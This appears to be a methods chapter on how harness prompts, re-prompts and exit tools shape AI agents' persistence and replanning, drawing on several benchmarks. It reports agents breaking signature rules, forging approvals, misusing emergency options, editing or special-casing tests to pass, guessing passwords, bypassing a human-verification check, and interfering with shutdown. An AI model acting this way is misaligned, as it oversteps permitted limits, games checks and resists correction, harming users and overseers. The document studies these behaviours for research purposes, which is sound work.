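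A language model can label many more logs than people can, but people need to check a sample of its work. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model agreed with human labelers on 86.7% of decisions, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (85.0%). Each decision was whether a run contained one of 17 types of error, so much of this agreement probably came from both answering no.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged too much when asked to look for faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark. The models caught 92% and 96% of the faults the researchers had found by hand, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's didn't match the researchers' list. Humans disagreed as well, and two teams that checked the same 50 tasks gave the same verdict on 41. A model that looks for replans might likewise flag too many. Dubois and colleagues suggest having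 the model cite the passage behind each label, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the log. They also suggest repeating the human check whenever the model doing the labeling changes.

### 192 failure signals, 16 changes of strategy

*Finding the Right Fit* applies this kind of coding to ten pairs of runs, covering five models, on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. In each pair, the same model attempts the same task once under the OpenHands harness and once under PI. The researchers coded every failure signal that the agent could act on.

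| Response | Events | Share | Resolved the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or targeted patch | 133 | 69% | 116 |
| Change of strategy | 16 | 8% | 16 |
| Repetition | 11 | 6% | Not reported |
| Anything else | 32 | 17% | Not reported |

The model started 180 of the 192 responses, or 94%, but this figure mostly describes repairs. Only 16 of the responses were changes of strategy, the closest match to replans. The published counts don't give the types of the 12 responses that the model didn't start on its own. If all 12 were changes of strategy, which is unlikely but possible, the model started only 4 of the 16.

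All 16 changes of strategy resolved the failure, compared with 87% of patches. This is weak evidence that changing strategy works better. If it worked only as often as patching, 16 independent cases would still all succeed about 11% of the time. Coders may also be more likely to label a step a change of strategy once they have seen it work.

Passing runs responded to failure signals with diagnosis or repair more often than failing runs (81% against 56%) and repeated themselves less often (1% against 11%). Much of the difference in repetition comes from one failing run, which produced seven of the 11 repetitions. The percentages imply roughly 100 responses in passing runs and 90 in failing runs, so about 10 of the 11 repetitions were in failing runs. Without the seven from that one run, the failing runs repeated themselves about 4% of the time.

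Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in a much larger set of 1,794 runs, with models from 2025. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap comes from the method, because coders decided in hindsight when recovery had become impossible. Half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12, while successful runs never reached it and so had longer to respond.

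In both studies, an easier task could have produced both the sensible response and the pass, so the response may not have caused the pass. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims from logs without an experiment.

### The same hung command under two harnesses

*Finding the Right Fit* reports GIMP runs in which the model Kimi K3 recovered from a hung command under openJiuwen but not under PI. The difference shows how much a log depends on what the harness returns.

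Under PI, the model's first call to GIMP hung. The model received no failure signal before the 40-minute deadline, so the log contains no response that could be labeled.

Under openJiuwen, two earlier GIMP calls had crashed and returned errors. The model responded with local repairs, labeled M: it moved its script into a file and simplified it. The next call hung. After the harness returned a timeout, the model worked out that the quit command was missing, found that GIMP had already written the output image, and checked the image pixel by pixel. These steps are also labeled M. When the model declared the task complete, the harness asked it to check again, and it ran one more test, labeled P. The whole run took 11 minutes. It was partly lucky, because the hung command could have failed before writing the image.

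The model is partly to blame for the outcome of the PI run, because PI lets it set a time limit on each command and it didn't set one. GPT-6 Astra set a time limit on 56–67% of its shell calls under PI. Across two benchmarks, 34 runs under PI ended with a command that never returned.

### Runs that the harness ended

The repeat detector in OpenHands ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the content the edit tool requires. In one of these runs, the model had finished designing a fix for a payments program. It then sent the same malformed edit four times, and the detector ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen.

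The repetitions in these runs are labeled M and count against the model. The ending is labeled S because the harness stopped the run, so it would be wrong to record that the model "gave up." The model received no final message, so we can't tell from the log whether a warning would have made it change course.

A run can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the model's choices. When a reply reaches the limit on output length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which later scored above zero. These continuations count as P even though the model had not decided to stop.

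### A "continue" message that changed the result

In a task from TUA-Bench, a set of general computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached a human-verification step, which websites use to block automated programs. Under openJiuwen, PI and DeepSeek Harness, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the step. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent the generic message it uses when the model stops without a completion marker, "Continue working on the original task". The model then completed the verification itself and finished the task, earning full marks.

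The initiator labels show that the model stopped and handed the step to a person in all three runs. The openJiuwen run continued only because of a P step. Judged by scores alone, the agent overcame an obstacle in that run and failed in the other two. Handing the step over may have been the better choice, since the check exists to make sure a person is present.

openJiuwen sent the message in 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 120 TUA-Bench tasks, and this was the only one of those nine where it changed the result compared with both other harnesses. This case shows that a re-prompt can get a model that has stopped to persist, but one case is too few to estimate how often that happens.

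### What an M label can't rule out

The 192 events come from only ten pairs of runs. *Finding the Right Fit* counts one run per task and doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. It also doesn't report how well its coders agreed, and with a count as small as 16, moving a few borderline patches into the other category would noticeably change the share of replans. Tools, settings and budgets also differed between the harnesses, so comparing the runs in a pair can't isolate the effect of any one component.

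More runs and more coders would fix these problems, but they wouldn't show what the harness's default prompt contributed. An M means that no harness message came between the failure and the response. But the default prompt was in the context the whole time, and if it included an instruction to keep going until the task was done, that instruction preceded every M in the log.

Gao and colleagues compared three agents and found that one spent a larger share of its actions evaluating its work. They noted that this might reflect both its maths tasks and the instructions in its logs to verify answers. They could not determine from labels how much each contributed.

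A P or S label is therefore enough to reject the claim that the model acted unaided. If the label is M, the experimenter still has to test the claim by running the agent without the standing instruction.

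## Vary the instructions and messages that tell the agent to continue

An experimenter can measure the effect of a completion instruction by running the same tasks with and without it, and can measure the effect of re-prompts the same way.

It's easy to overlook a user's instructions when a run is impressive. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the company Cognition, a user named Alberti recalls telling Claude Fable 5 at bedtime to keep working: "don't stop until I wake up". The model worked for eight hours and made real progress, which the story attributes to its staying clear-headed in messy context. The model did the work, but because Alberti had asked it not to stop, the run can't show how long it would have continued without that instruction.

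### Completion instructions are standard advice

OpenAI's April 2025 guide *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting three reminders in every agent prompt. One is the completion instruction "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". Another encourages the model to use its tools instead of guessing, and the third encourages it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. Together they raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, by close to 20%. OpenAI gives a separate figure for planning (4%) but none for the completion instruction.

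OpenAI listed persistence first among its tips for moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and its *Using GPT-6.2* still offers a prompt with the words "persist until you've completed the task the user asked for". The newer guide also lists reasons to stop, such as a concrete block, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible step. It adds that a higher reasoning-effort setting can help the model persist through its final checks, so an experimenter can change persistence without changing the prompt.

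Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives similar advice. It says the model sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step instead of taking it, or by asking permission for work the user has already requested. It suggests adding prompt text that tells the model to do any work it has just promised, including retrying after errors. Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the opening of that text, which tells the model that the user isn't watching. An experimenter who searched a prompt for phrases like "keep going" would miss this opening because it doesn't order the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all the current Claude models, includes a more direct instruction for very long tasks: "Always be as persistent and autonomous as possible".

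Google's version matters most for replanning. Google's *プロンプト設計戦略* ("Prompt design strategies") contains an agent template that tells the model not to give up until it has exhausted its reasoning. The model must retry after a temporary error, but after any other error, "you must change your strategy or arguments, not repeat the same failed call". With this template, a model that tries another approach after a permission error is following an instruction, although it still has to come up with the approach.

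### Unfinished-Bench

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026), a large experiment, shows how much this kind of support can change an agent's behaviour. It tested 12 open models on office tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a rule. In one task, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The approvers are away until the run ends and no tool can reach them, so the agent must either break the rule to complete the task or stop short and report.

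The 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organisations. Each has three versions: the rule appears in an internal document, the user states the same rule in the request, or there is no rule. Each version has two variants with different names and amounts. Code checks whether the agent changed the item that the rule protects, so the agent's own account doesn't affect the score.

The researchers ran every task that had a rule once without persistence and once with it. Including the controls, this came to 13,968 runs. The persistence condition had three parts:

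- The harness, Hermes Agent, kept the completion instructions in its default system prompt. The researchers removed them from the other runs.
- The user's request ended with a sentence that included "don't stop until it's fully done, and don't leave it unfinished".
- Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness sent a re-prompt, up to six times. Each one opened with a marker line stating that the message was automatic and not from the user, then told the agent to reread the request and keep going.

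| | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, rule in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Violations, rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Median tool calls per run | 22 | 41 |
| Median model calls per run | 18 | 40 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the rule in a document, gpt-oss-120b's violation rate rose from 64.9% to 89.7%, and GLM 5.3's rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, significantly so in 14 (in the statistical sense). They fell slightly in two, and GLM 5.3 never broke a rule that the user had stated.

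Part of the spread could come from the harness, because Hermes Agent doesn't give every model the same default instructions. Most models get two passages about finishing the work. Gemma 4 gets a third, gpt-oss gets an extra block about persisting with tools, and Muse Glimmer 30B gets only one passage. These are the six models with the most violations. The instructions can't explain why those models broke document rules in 50–66% of runs even without persistence. Persistence raised that rate by 15 to 25 points for these six and by at most 9 for the others, and the instructions might explain some of that difference. But Muse Glimmer received the least text and still rose by 16 points, so the text can't explain all of the difference.

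Rule violations and replans overlap but are not the same. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 178 violations from tasks where the agent had kept the rule without persistence. Most commonly, in 52 runs, the agent used an emergency option after the normal route was blocked, which counts as a replan. In another 14 runs, the agent resubmitted something after a rejection.

One run by Gemma 4 12B shows how a re-prompt can lead to a new plan. The model had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, the tool rejected this, and the model stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second re-prompt, it noted that the emergency option was only for payments a bank had returned, and then used it anyway. A coder would label that step a replan with initiator P. When the user had stated the same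 rule in the request, the model did not take that step after any of the six re-prompts.

Because tool calls nearly doubled, counting replans per run can mislead. An agent that makes more calls will probably meet more failures, so it may replan more often without being more likely to replan after a given failure. It's better to compare the share of failures that lead to a replan. The response to the first failure gives the clearest comparison, because after that the agents no longer face the same situations.

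### A re-prompt with the request taken out

A re-prompt gives the agent another turn and also tells it to continue. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues ran a control in which the harness sent only the marker line whenever the agent stopped. These runs had no completion instructions either.

The bare marker had almost no effect. Averaged over the 12 models, it raised violations by 1.2 points for document rules and 0.2 points for user-stated rules, compared with 11.4 and 3.8 points for the full persistence condition. The median number of tool calls was 24, only two more than without any message, so agents mostly seem to have used the extra turns to stop again. The difference was significant in one of the 24 combinations of model and rule type (gpt-oss-120b with document rules, up 12.4 points), which can easily occur by chance in that many tests.

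This is good evidence that an extra turn by itself doesn't make agents persist. The evidence is weaker for individual models, because each comparison uses 97 pairs of runs. For example, the results for gpt-oss-20b with document rules are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14.

Lee and colleagues infer that the effect of re-prompts comes mostly from the sentence telling the agent to continue, but they sent the bare marker only to agents without completion instructions. If the prompt already says not to stop until the work is done, even the bare marker might remind the agent of that instruction.

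The agents apparently rarely took a re-prompt as the user's permission to break the rule. The judge found this interpretation in 4 of the 91 violations where the agent had received a re-prompt.

### How much happened before any re-prompt

In 439 pairs of runs, the model broke the rule only with persistence. In half of these pairs (219), it did so before any re-prompt arrived, when the completion instructions were the only part of the persistence condition it had received. Lee and colleagues conclude that re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations.

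However, this conclusion doesn't allow for chance. Each combination of model, task and condition ran only once, so some pairs would differ even if persistence did nothing. The violation rates show roughly how many pairs went the other way, with a violation only in the run without persistence. Each rule position has 12 × 194 = 2,328 pairs, so the net increase in violations was

0.114 × 2,328 + 0.038 × 2,328 ≈ 354.

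The net increase is 439 minus the number of pairs that went the other way, so about 85 pairs went the other way. Counting model by model avoids the rounding in the averages and gives 83 such pairs, for a net increase of 356.

If persistence had no effect, the 522 pairs that differed would have split into about 261 on each side. They split 439 to 83, which is far too uneven to be chance, so the overall effect is real. But the 83 pairs that went the other way suggest that a similar number of the 439 are also due to chance.

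A run without persistence ends the first time the agent stops, so it can break the rule only before that point. If persistence had no effect, runs with persistence would break the rule just as often before their first stop, and never after it. The chance pairs therefore belong with the 219 that came before any re-prompt, and subtracting them leaves 136.

On this estimate, the completion instructions by themselves account for about 38% of the 356 added violations, and the other 62% came only after a re-prompt. The 38% is probably a little high, because a few pairs that would have counted as reverse pairs will instead have ended with a violation after a re-prompt. So re-prompts, sent to agents that also had the instructions, probably account for more than half of the increase. Several runs per task would make this estimate much firmer.

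How often the rule was broken before any re-prompt also differed between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke it that early in 4 of its 19 pairs with document rules, and Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next did in 11 of its 13 pairs with user-stated rules.

### Four conditions instead of two

Lee and colleagues switched the instructions and the re-prompts on together, so their main comparison can't show what either does alone. Separating their effects takes a 2×2 design, which tests every combination. The table shows what is known about each cell, with the two rule positions combined.

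| | No re-prompts | Re-prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No completion instructions | 18.4% violations | Not run |
| Completion instructions | About 21%, estimated | 26.1% violations |

Anyone with the logs from the runs with persistence could replace the estimate for the instructions-only cell with a count by scoring each run at the agent's first stop. The harness sends no re-prompt before then, so up to that point the agent has had only the instructions. The cell with re-prompts but no completion instructions would need new runs.

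The interaction is the number of points re-prompts add when the instructions are present, minus the number they add when the instructions are absent. Here, re-prompts add about 5 points with the instructions. If they also add 5 points without the instructions, there is no interaction and each effect can be reported separately. If they add nothing without the instructions, it makes no sense to say how much of the increase comes from re-prompts alone, because they work only in combination with the instructions.

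A third column for the bare marker would show whether it has more effect when the prompt already includes an instruction to finish. To separate the effect of the system prompt's instructions from that of the user's sentence, an experimenter would also have to vary those two independently, which doubles the number of conditions.

A study of replanning should measure, in each cell, how the agent responds to a failure instead of whether it commits a violation. Coders should record retries, local repairs and replans separately, because an instruction to complete the task could make an agent retry more often without making it more likely to change its plan.

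The experimenter should include or omit the completion instruction before the run begins. Restoring the state just after a failure and deleting the instruction from one copy gives both copies the same obstacle, but model providers now check for edits to earlier text. After such an edit, OpenAI's interface drops GPT-6.2's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic's interface either rejects the request to Claude Fable 5.1 or drops the reasoning, depending on a setting. If the reasoning is dropped, the edited copy loses both the instruction and the thinking that led up to the failure, while the unedited copy keeps both. If restoring a state is essential, the experimenter should remove the earlier reasoning from both copies.

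An instruction's position can also change by accident. Starting with GPT-6.2, text in the "instructions" field of OpenAI's interface goes after the input. A harness that uses this field may therefore place the same sentence at the start of the context for an older model and at the end for a newer one.

### Wording, feedback and tools in ImpossibleBench

An instruction about how to finish can matter as much as an instruction to continue. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 4, a test might require 5. An agent can pass such a test only by cheating, for instance by editing the test file or writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected value. An agent that cheats after an honest attempt fails has replanned, so the benchmark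 also records unwanted replanning.

The researchers compared four prompts on 103 tasks with contradictory tests. All four forbade the agent to modify the tests. The loosest told it to implement the function and pass all tests, and the next left out the words about passing. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks under both. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

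Cheating thus stayed high even without the instruction to pass all tests. The agent still received failing tests, which may have put enough pressure on it to cheat. The strictest prompt reduced cheating far more, but it added several things at once, including an acceptable way to end the task.

The four prompts made no significant difference on the original, solvable tasks, so a team that tested its prompts only on tasks like these could have concluded that the wording didn't matter. Experimenters should pilot their prompts on tasks with the kind of obstacle they want to study.

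The prompt's wording mattered less on larger tasks, where the agent worked in a real code repository. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The models are all from 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of task is a reason not to assume that a prompt will have the same effect on both.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit several times, with a report on the failed tests after each attempt. Averaged over the models, this raised the pass rate on solvable repository tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. No message told the agent to continue, but after each rejected submission the agent learned that it had failed and could try again. An experimenter who varies re-prompts should therefore keep the number of allowed submissions the same.

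Finally, they compared a minimal harness with a fuller one that had an editor and other tools. Agents cheated more under the fuller harness on the repository tasks, and most models also did so on the single-function tasks, with o3 as the main exception. The researchers suspect this is because much of the models' training used harnesses with tools. For the single-function tasks, a simpler possible explanation is that the fuller harness allowed 25 turns and the minimal one only 10. The headline figures for GPT-5 don't isolate the harness's effect either, because they differ in both task and harness. When a single test had been altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repository tasks under the fuller harness and 2.9% of single-function tasks under the minimal one.

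### When the instructions conflict

A similar problem arose in 2025, when researchers reported that some models, while working through a set of tasks, interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down. One interpretation was that the models were resisting shutdown. Critics replied that the prompt had told the models to complete the tasks but had not made clear that shutdown took priority. On their account, the models had followed one of two conflicting instructions, and the persistence came from the prompt.

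An experimenter can test the critics' account by stating plainly which instruction takes priority and running the tasks again. If the interference disappears, ambiguity was probably a large part of the cause. If it continues at a similar rate, ambiguity can't explain it. But the clarified prompt introduces its own bias, because a model that allows a shutdown when explicitly told to may not allow one when nobody has mentioned the subject. Both results are worth reporting, each with the prompt that produced it.

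The denied edit is ambiguous in the same way, because the user's request conflicts with the restriction on the folder. A model that launches the service with an option that overrides the setting may have judged that the user would approve, or it may have given the request too much weight. If the prompt doesn't specify whether the restriction covers the setting or only the file, the results won't distinguish these two explanations.

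### Writing a neutral prompt

A neutral prompt tells the agent what the task is and how the run works, and pushes it as little as possible toward either continuing or stopping. For the denied edit, it could read:

> Raise the web service's time limit from 30 seconds to 60. You can use the tools listed below. The run ends when you send a reply without a tool call. In that reply, describe the current state of the service.

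The agent can write the report requested in the last sentence equally well after success or failure. "Confirm that the limit is now 60 seconds" would assume success, and "explain what prevented you" would assume failure.

Some rules follow from the evidence above:

- Remove every sentence about finishing, persisting or not giving up. Check the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request, since a harness may add instructions in any of them.
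- Remove instructions about how to respond to errors, such as Google's rule about changing strategy. These ask for the very behaviour that the experiment measures.
- Leave out statements that the user is absent or can't answer, unless they are part of what the experiment varies. If the user's absence is essential to the task, put the same sentence in every condition.
- Look for tools that encourage completion. Lee and colleagues kept the harness's guidance on its to-do list in all their runs, including those without persistence, and an unfinished item on a list may lead a model to carry on.
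- If a rule can conflict with the goal, say which one takes priority, and use the same words in every condition. The exception is an experiment about the ambiguity itself.
- Fix the reasoning effort, the number of turns and the number of submissions.
- When removing an instruction, put an irrelevant sentence of similar length in its place, such as "The service runs on a single Linux machine." The two prompts then differ in content but not in length.
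- Write several versions of both the neutral prompt and the completion instruction. If the result holds for only one wording, it is a result about that wording.

Recent models appear to keep working well when this much text is removed. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A short prompt can therefore support normal performance, but the agents may still respond to failures differently, a change that ordinary coding scores can miss, as they did in ImpossibleBench.

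### "No prompt is neutral"

One possible objection to this method is that a prompt with no stopping instructions doesn't reveal what the model would do free of influence, because the model falls back on habits from its training. Those habits differ between models, and developers adjust them from one release to the next. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.1 may announce work instead of doing it. One model may also interpret a lack of stopping instructions as permission to stop, while another may interpret it as an expectation that it will finish.

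No prompt is neutral, but an experimenter can still measure the effect of a completion instruction by comparing the results of two prompts that differ only in that instruction. The lack of a neutral prompt matters only for claims that the model replans at a certain rate "by itself". Such a rate is always relative to a harness that the experimenter writes down, and the prompt is part of that harness.

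The experimenter can measure how much the choice of prompt matters by comparing at least three versions: one that pushes the agent to continue, one that pushes it to stop, and the neutral one. Anthropic's general guide has wording for the first two. It includes the line about being as persistent as possible and a sample instruction to say so if a task is infeasible instead of working around the problem.

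If the rate of replanning is nearly the same under all three versions, it hardly matters which one is called "neutral". GLM 5.3 comes close to this in Unfinished-Bench, where the full persistence condition barely changed its violation rate, although no condition pushed it toward stopping and its near-zero rate had little room to fall. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the prompt. For a model like that, reporting a single rate under one carefully chosen prompt would mislead readers, so the write-up should give the whole range and the wording that produced each end of it.

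## Give the agent an accepted way to stop

Even with a neutral prompt, a run can't show much about a model's persistence if the harness doesn't let the agent stop. Suppose the model in the denied-edit example decides to leave the restricted folder alone. If the harness accepts only a finished task, or starts another turn whenever the model stops, the model will still be making tool calls at step 50, and some of them may look like new plans.

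An exit option is a tool or an accepted reply that lets the agent end a run without finishing the task. If the model continues when it could have stopped, its persistence is better evidence about the model.

In ImpossibleBench's repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues told agents to stop at a flawed test, but their harness still required a fixed number of turns. They also tested telling agents to submit the string "flag_for_human_intervention" if they found an error in the task, which ended the run. With this addition, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

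### What to check in the harness

The audit of the harness should answer four questions about stopping.

- Is there an exit option? Inspect's react() agent ends its work with submit(), and the default prompt tells the model to call it "when you have completed the task". A model could submit "I couldn't change the file", but the prompt doesn't mention that possibility.
- Does the model know about it? In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the baseline prompt tells the agent to run some checks before calling a tool named task_complete. It also states that there is no human intervention, which gives the model little reason to think that reporting a problem would help.
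- Does using it end the run? In *AgentGA* (2026), the agent can ask to finish, but checks on its plan and a final audit can send it back to work.
- What happens after a reply without a tool call? According to UK AISI, submit=False makes react() end the run, but then a forgotten tool call also counts as stopping. A separate exit tool avoids the problem, because the model has to call it deliberately.

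The log also has to show who stopped the run. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 64 terminal tasks that it could not properly complete. The accepted way to abandon a task was to write a file named infeasible.md. In one condition, the harness could write this file itself after inspecting the environment. A scorer that checked only for the file credited the agent with stopping in 53 of the 64 tasks, but the agent hadn't written any of those files.

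Scoring rules for stopping can also penalize behavior that meets the definition of a replan. When a necessary tool keeps failing, *AgentAbstain* (2026) accepts a plain report that the agent can't complete the task. It marks the agent down for working around the failure with other tools and presenting the result as complete. That workaround is a replan, so an agent that replans often can score badly on stopping.

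### Twelve blockers and a marked step

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured what an exit option does to persistence. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python repositories and adds one of twelve blockers to the agent's environment:

- Six are persistent barriers that only outside help can remove, such as source files the agent has no permission to change.
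- Three prevent the agent from testing its work but still let it edit the code.
- Two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed calls.
- In the remaining one, the reported bug is already gone.

Eight models attempted the tasks, with and without an escalation tool, for 19,371 runs of at most 80 steps each.

For all but the temporary faults, the researchers defined what evidence an agent needs to establish the problem. If the source files are write-protected, the agent needs a denied write, plus either a listing of who owns them or a refused attempt to change their permissions. For a missing package, it needs a failed import and a failed attempt to install it. For a lost sandbox, it needs three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault produces the same error twice and then clears.

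A script finds the first step at which a run meets the rule, so no coder has to judge in hindsight when the agent should have known. With persistent barriers, runs first met the rule at step 7.5 on average. Everything after that step counts as continued work despite sufficient evidence.

The step at which the agent has sufficient evidence depends on how the rule is written and applied. In one run by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that step is 5 in the paper's main text and 13 in its appendix. The difference hardly matters there because the agent continued to step 80, but it would matter for an agent that stops a few calls after reaching sufficient evidence.

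### What the escalation tool changed

With the basic interface, the agent could run commands, edit files and call task_complete, which has one field for stating that the work is unverified and another for explaining why. The second interface added escalate_to_human, a tool that ends the run and files a ticket describing the blocker and the help needed. It also added instructions to use this tool for persistent infrastructure problems the agent couldn't resolve.

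The results below cover 4,271 pairs of runs with persistent barriers in which both runs reached sufficient evidence.

| | Basic interface | With tool and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs the agent ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

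Agents found sufficient evidence at almost the same average step under both interfaces (7.51 and 7.52), so the new interface seems to have changed how they acted on the evidence, not how quickly they found it.

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and tampering with existing tests, and a request counted even if the environment refused it. In the paired runs with persistent barriers, all of them came after the agent had sufficient evidence. A shorter run leaves less time for such a request, which explains part of the drop. But the number of runs with an unsafe request also fell relative to the amount of work, from about 1.0 to 0.4 per 1,000 calls after the evidence. This comparison may still overstate the tool's benefit if agents turn to unsafe requests late. In the Gemini run mentioned above, the agent didn't start guessing passwords until step 69.

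### Differences between the models

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. This table covers all runs with persistent barriers, but the call counts include only those with sufficient evidence.

| Model | Calls after evidence, basic interface | Change with tool | Budget exhausted, basic interface | Budget exhausted, with tool | Runs ending in a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
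| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | −30.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | −42.4 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | −4.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | −0.9 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

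The two Qwen models changed least. The smaller one rarely used the new tool, but it had less need for it because it already ended 96.5% of its runs by calling task_complete and marking the work as unverified.

The exit option also changed which model looked more persistent. Under the basic interface, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more than twice as many calls after the evidence as Qwen3-Coder 480B. With the escalation tool, Gemini made fewer calls than Qwen, about 14 compared with 18. Anyone who ranks models by persistence should therefore say which exit options the models had.

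A count of calls also doesn't show whether a model was retrying or replanning. After losing the sandbox early in a run, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 further calls on average under the basic interface. About 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Kimi was mostly retrying. Haiku kept sending different requests, but a different command can still serve the same plan, so someone would have to label the runs to find out how often Haiku replanned.

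### Were the agents forced to continue?

The basic interface let agents end a run honestly without finishing the task, so those that continued to step 80 weren't forced to. Whenever a barrier persisted, both GPT-5.6 models ended the run themselves. Kimi's and Haiku's persistence is therefore better evidence about those models than it would be in a harness with no way to stop.

However, a model that hadn't finished may not have seen a tool named task_complete as a way to stop. It also couldn't end the run with a single message saying it was stuck, because it took three text-only replies in a row to end a run that way.

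It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool and how much from the instructions, since Chen, Zhao and colleagues added them together. Wording can have a large effect even when the agent gains no new way to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents ambiguous requests in 144 simulated situations where a mistake could do harm. One prompt told the agent it could quit at any time. Another told it it must quit in any of four cases, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences. Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 34% of tasks with the first prompt and 72% with the second, and GPT-5's rate rose from 0.7% to 11.8%.

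Under both prompts, quitting meant giving a final answer that explained the decision. The agent could have done this anyway, so the difference came from the instructions.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine coding problems with faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. The study separately varied whether agents had a tool for reporting the fault and whether a written policy prohibited hard-coding answers or editing the tests. The table shows how often agents hard-coded answers or edited the tests.

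| | No escalation tool | Escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool and the policy had almost no interaction on the odds scale. In Gomez's statistical model, the tool alone cut the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.14 and the policy alone by a factor of 4.10. If the two effects multiplied, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 8.8, and the measured figure was 9.2. In percentage points, there looks like an interaction, because the tool lowered the rate by 8.6 points without the policy and by 4.4 with it, but the starting rate was also lower with the policy. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

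Agents used the escalation tool in 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it, so giving agents an exit option doesn't guarantee that they'll use it. Even in the tool-only condition, the prompt included the advice that escalation "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of this advice.

For an experiment on replanning, the exit tool needs a description that doesn't recommend stopping. For the denied edit, it could be:

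> end_run(report): Ends the run immediately. You can call this whether or not the task is finished. In the report, describe the current state of the service.

The experimenter can then vary advice about when to stop as a separate factor. If agents persist much less with the neutral tool than without it, they had persisted partly because they had no accepted way to stop. If their behavior changes only when they also receive advice, the experimenter has mostly measured the effect of the advice.

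### Stopping too early

An exit option can also end runs that would have recovered. In one of ImpasseBench's temporary faults, the sandbox rejects two calls and then works again. The agent had the escalation tool in 816 runs with this fault and handed the task over in ten of them, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi. All ten runs left an empty patch and failed the tests.

Terra's success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, or 13 fewer repairs in 204 runs. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the early handoffs can't explain all of it, because five of the 13 came from the other temporary fault, where no agent handed over. Across all eight models, the success rate with the temporary sandbox fault barely changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

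Which tool failed first may have mattered. Terra handed over in nine of the 15 runs where the editing tool failed first, but in none of the 87 where a shell command did. The researchers didn't assign which tool would fail first, so something else about those runs could explain the difference.

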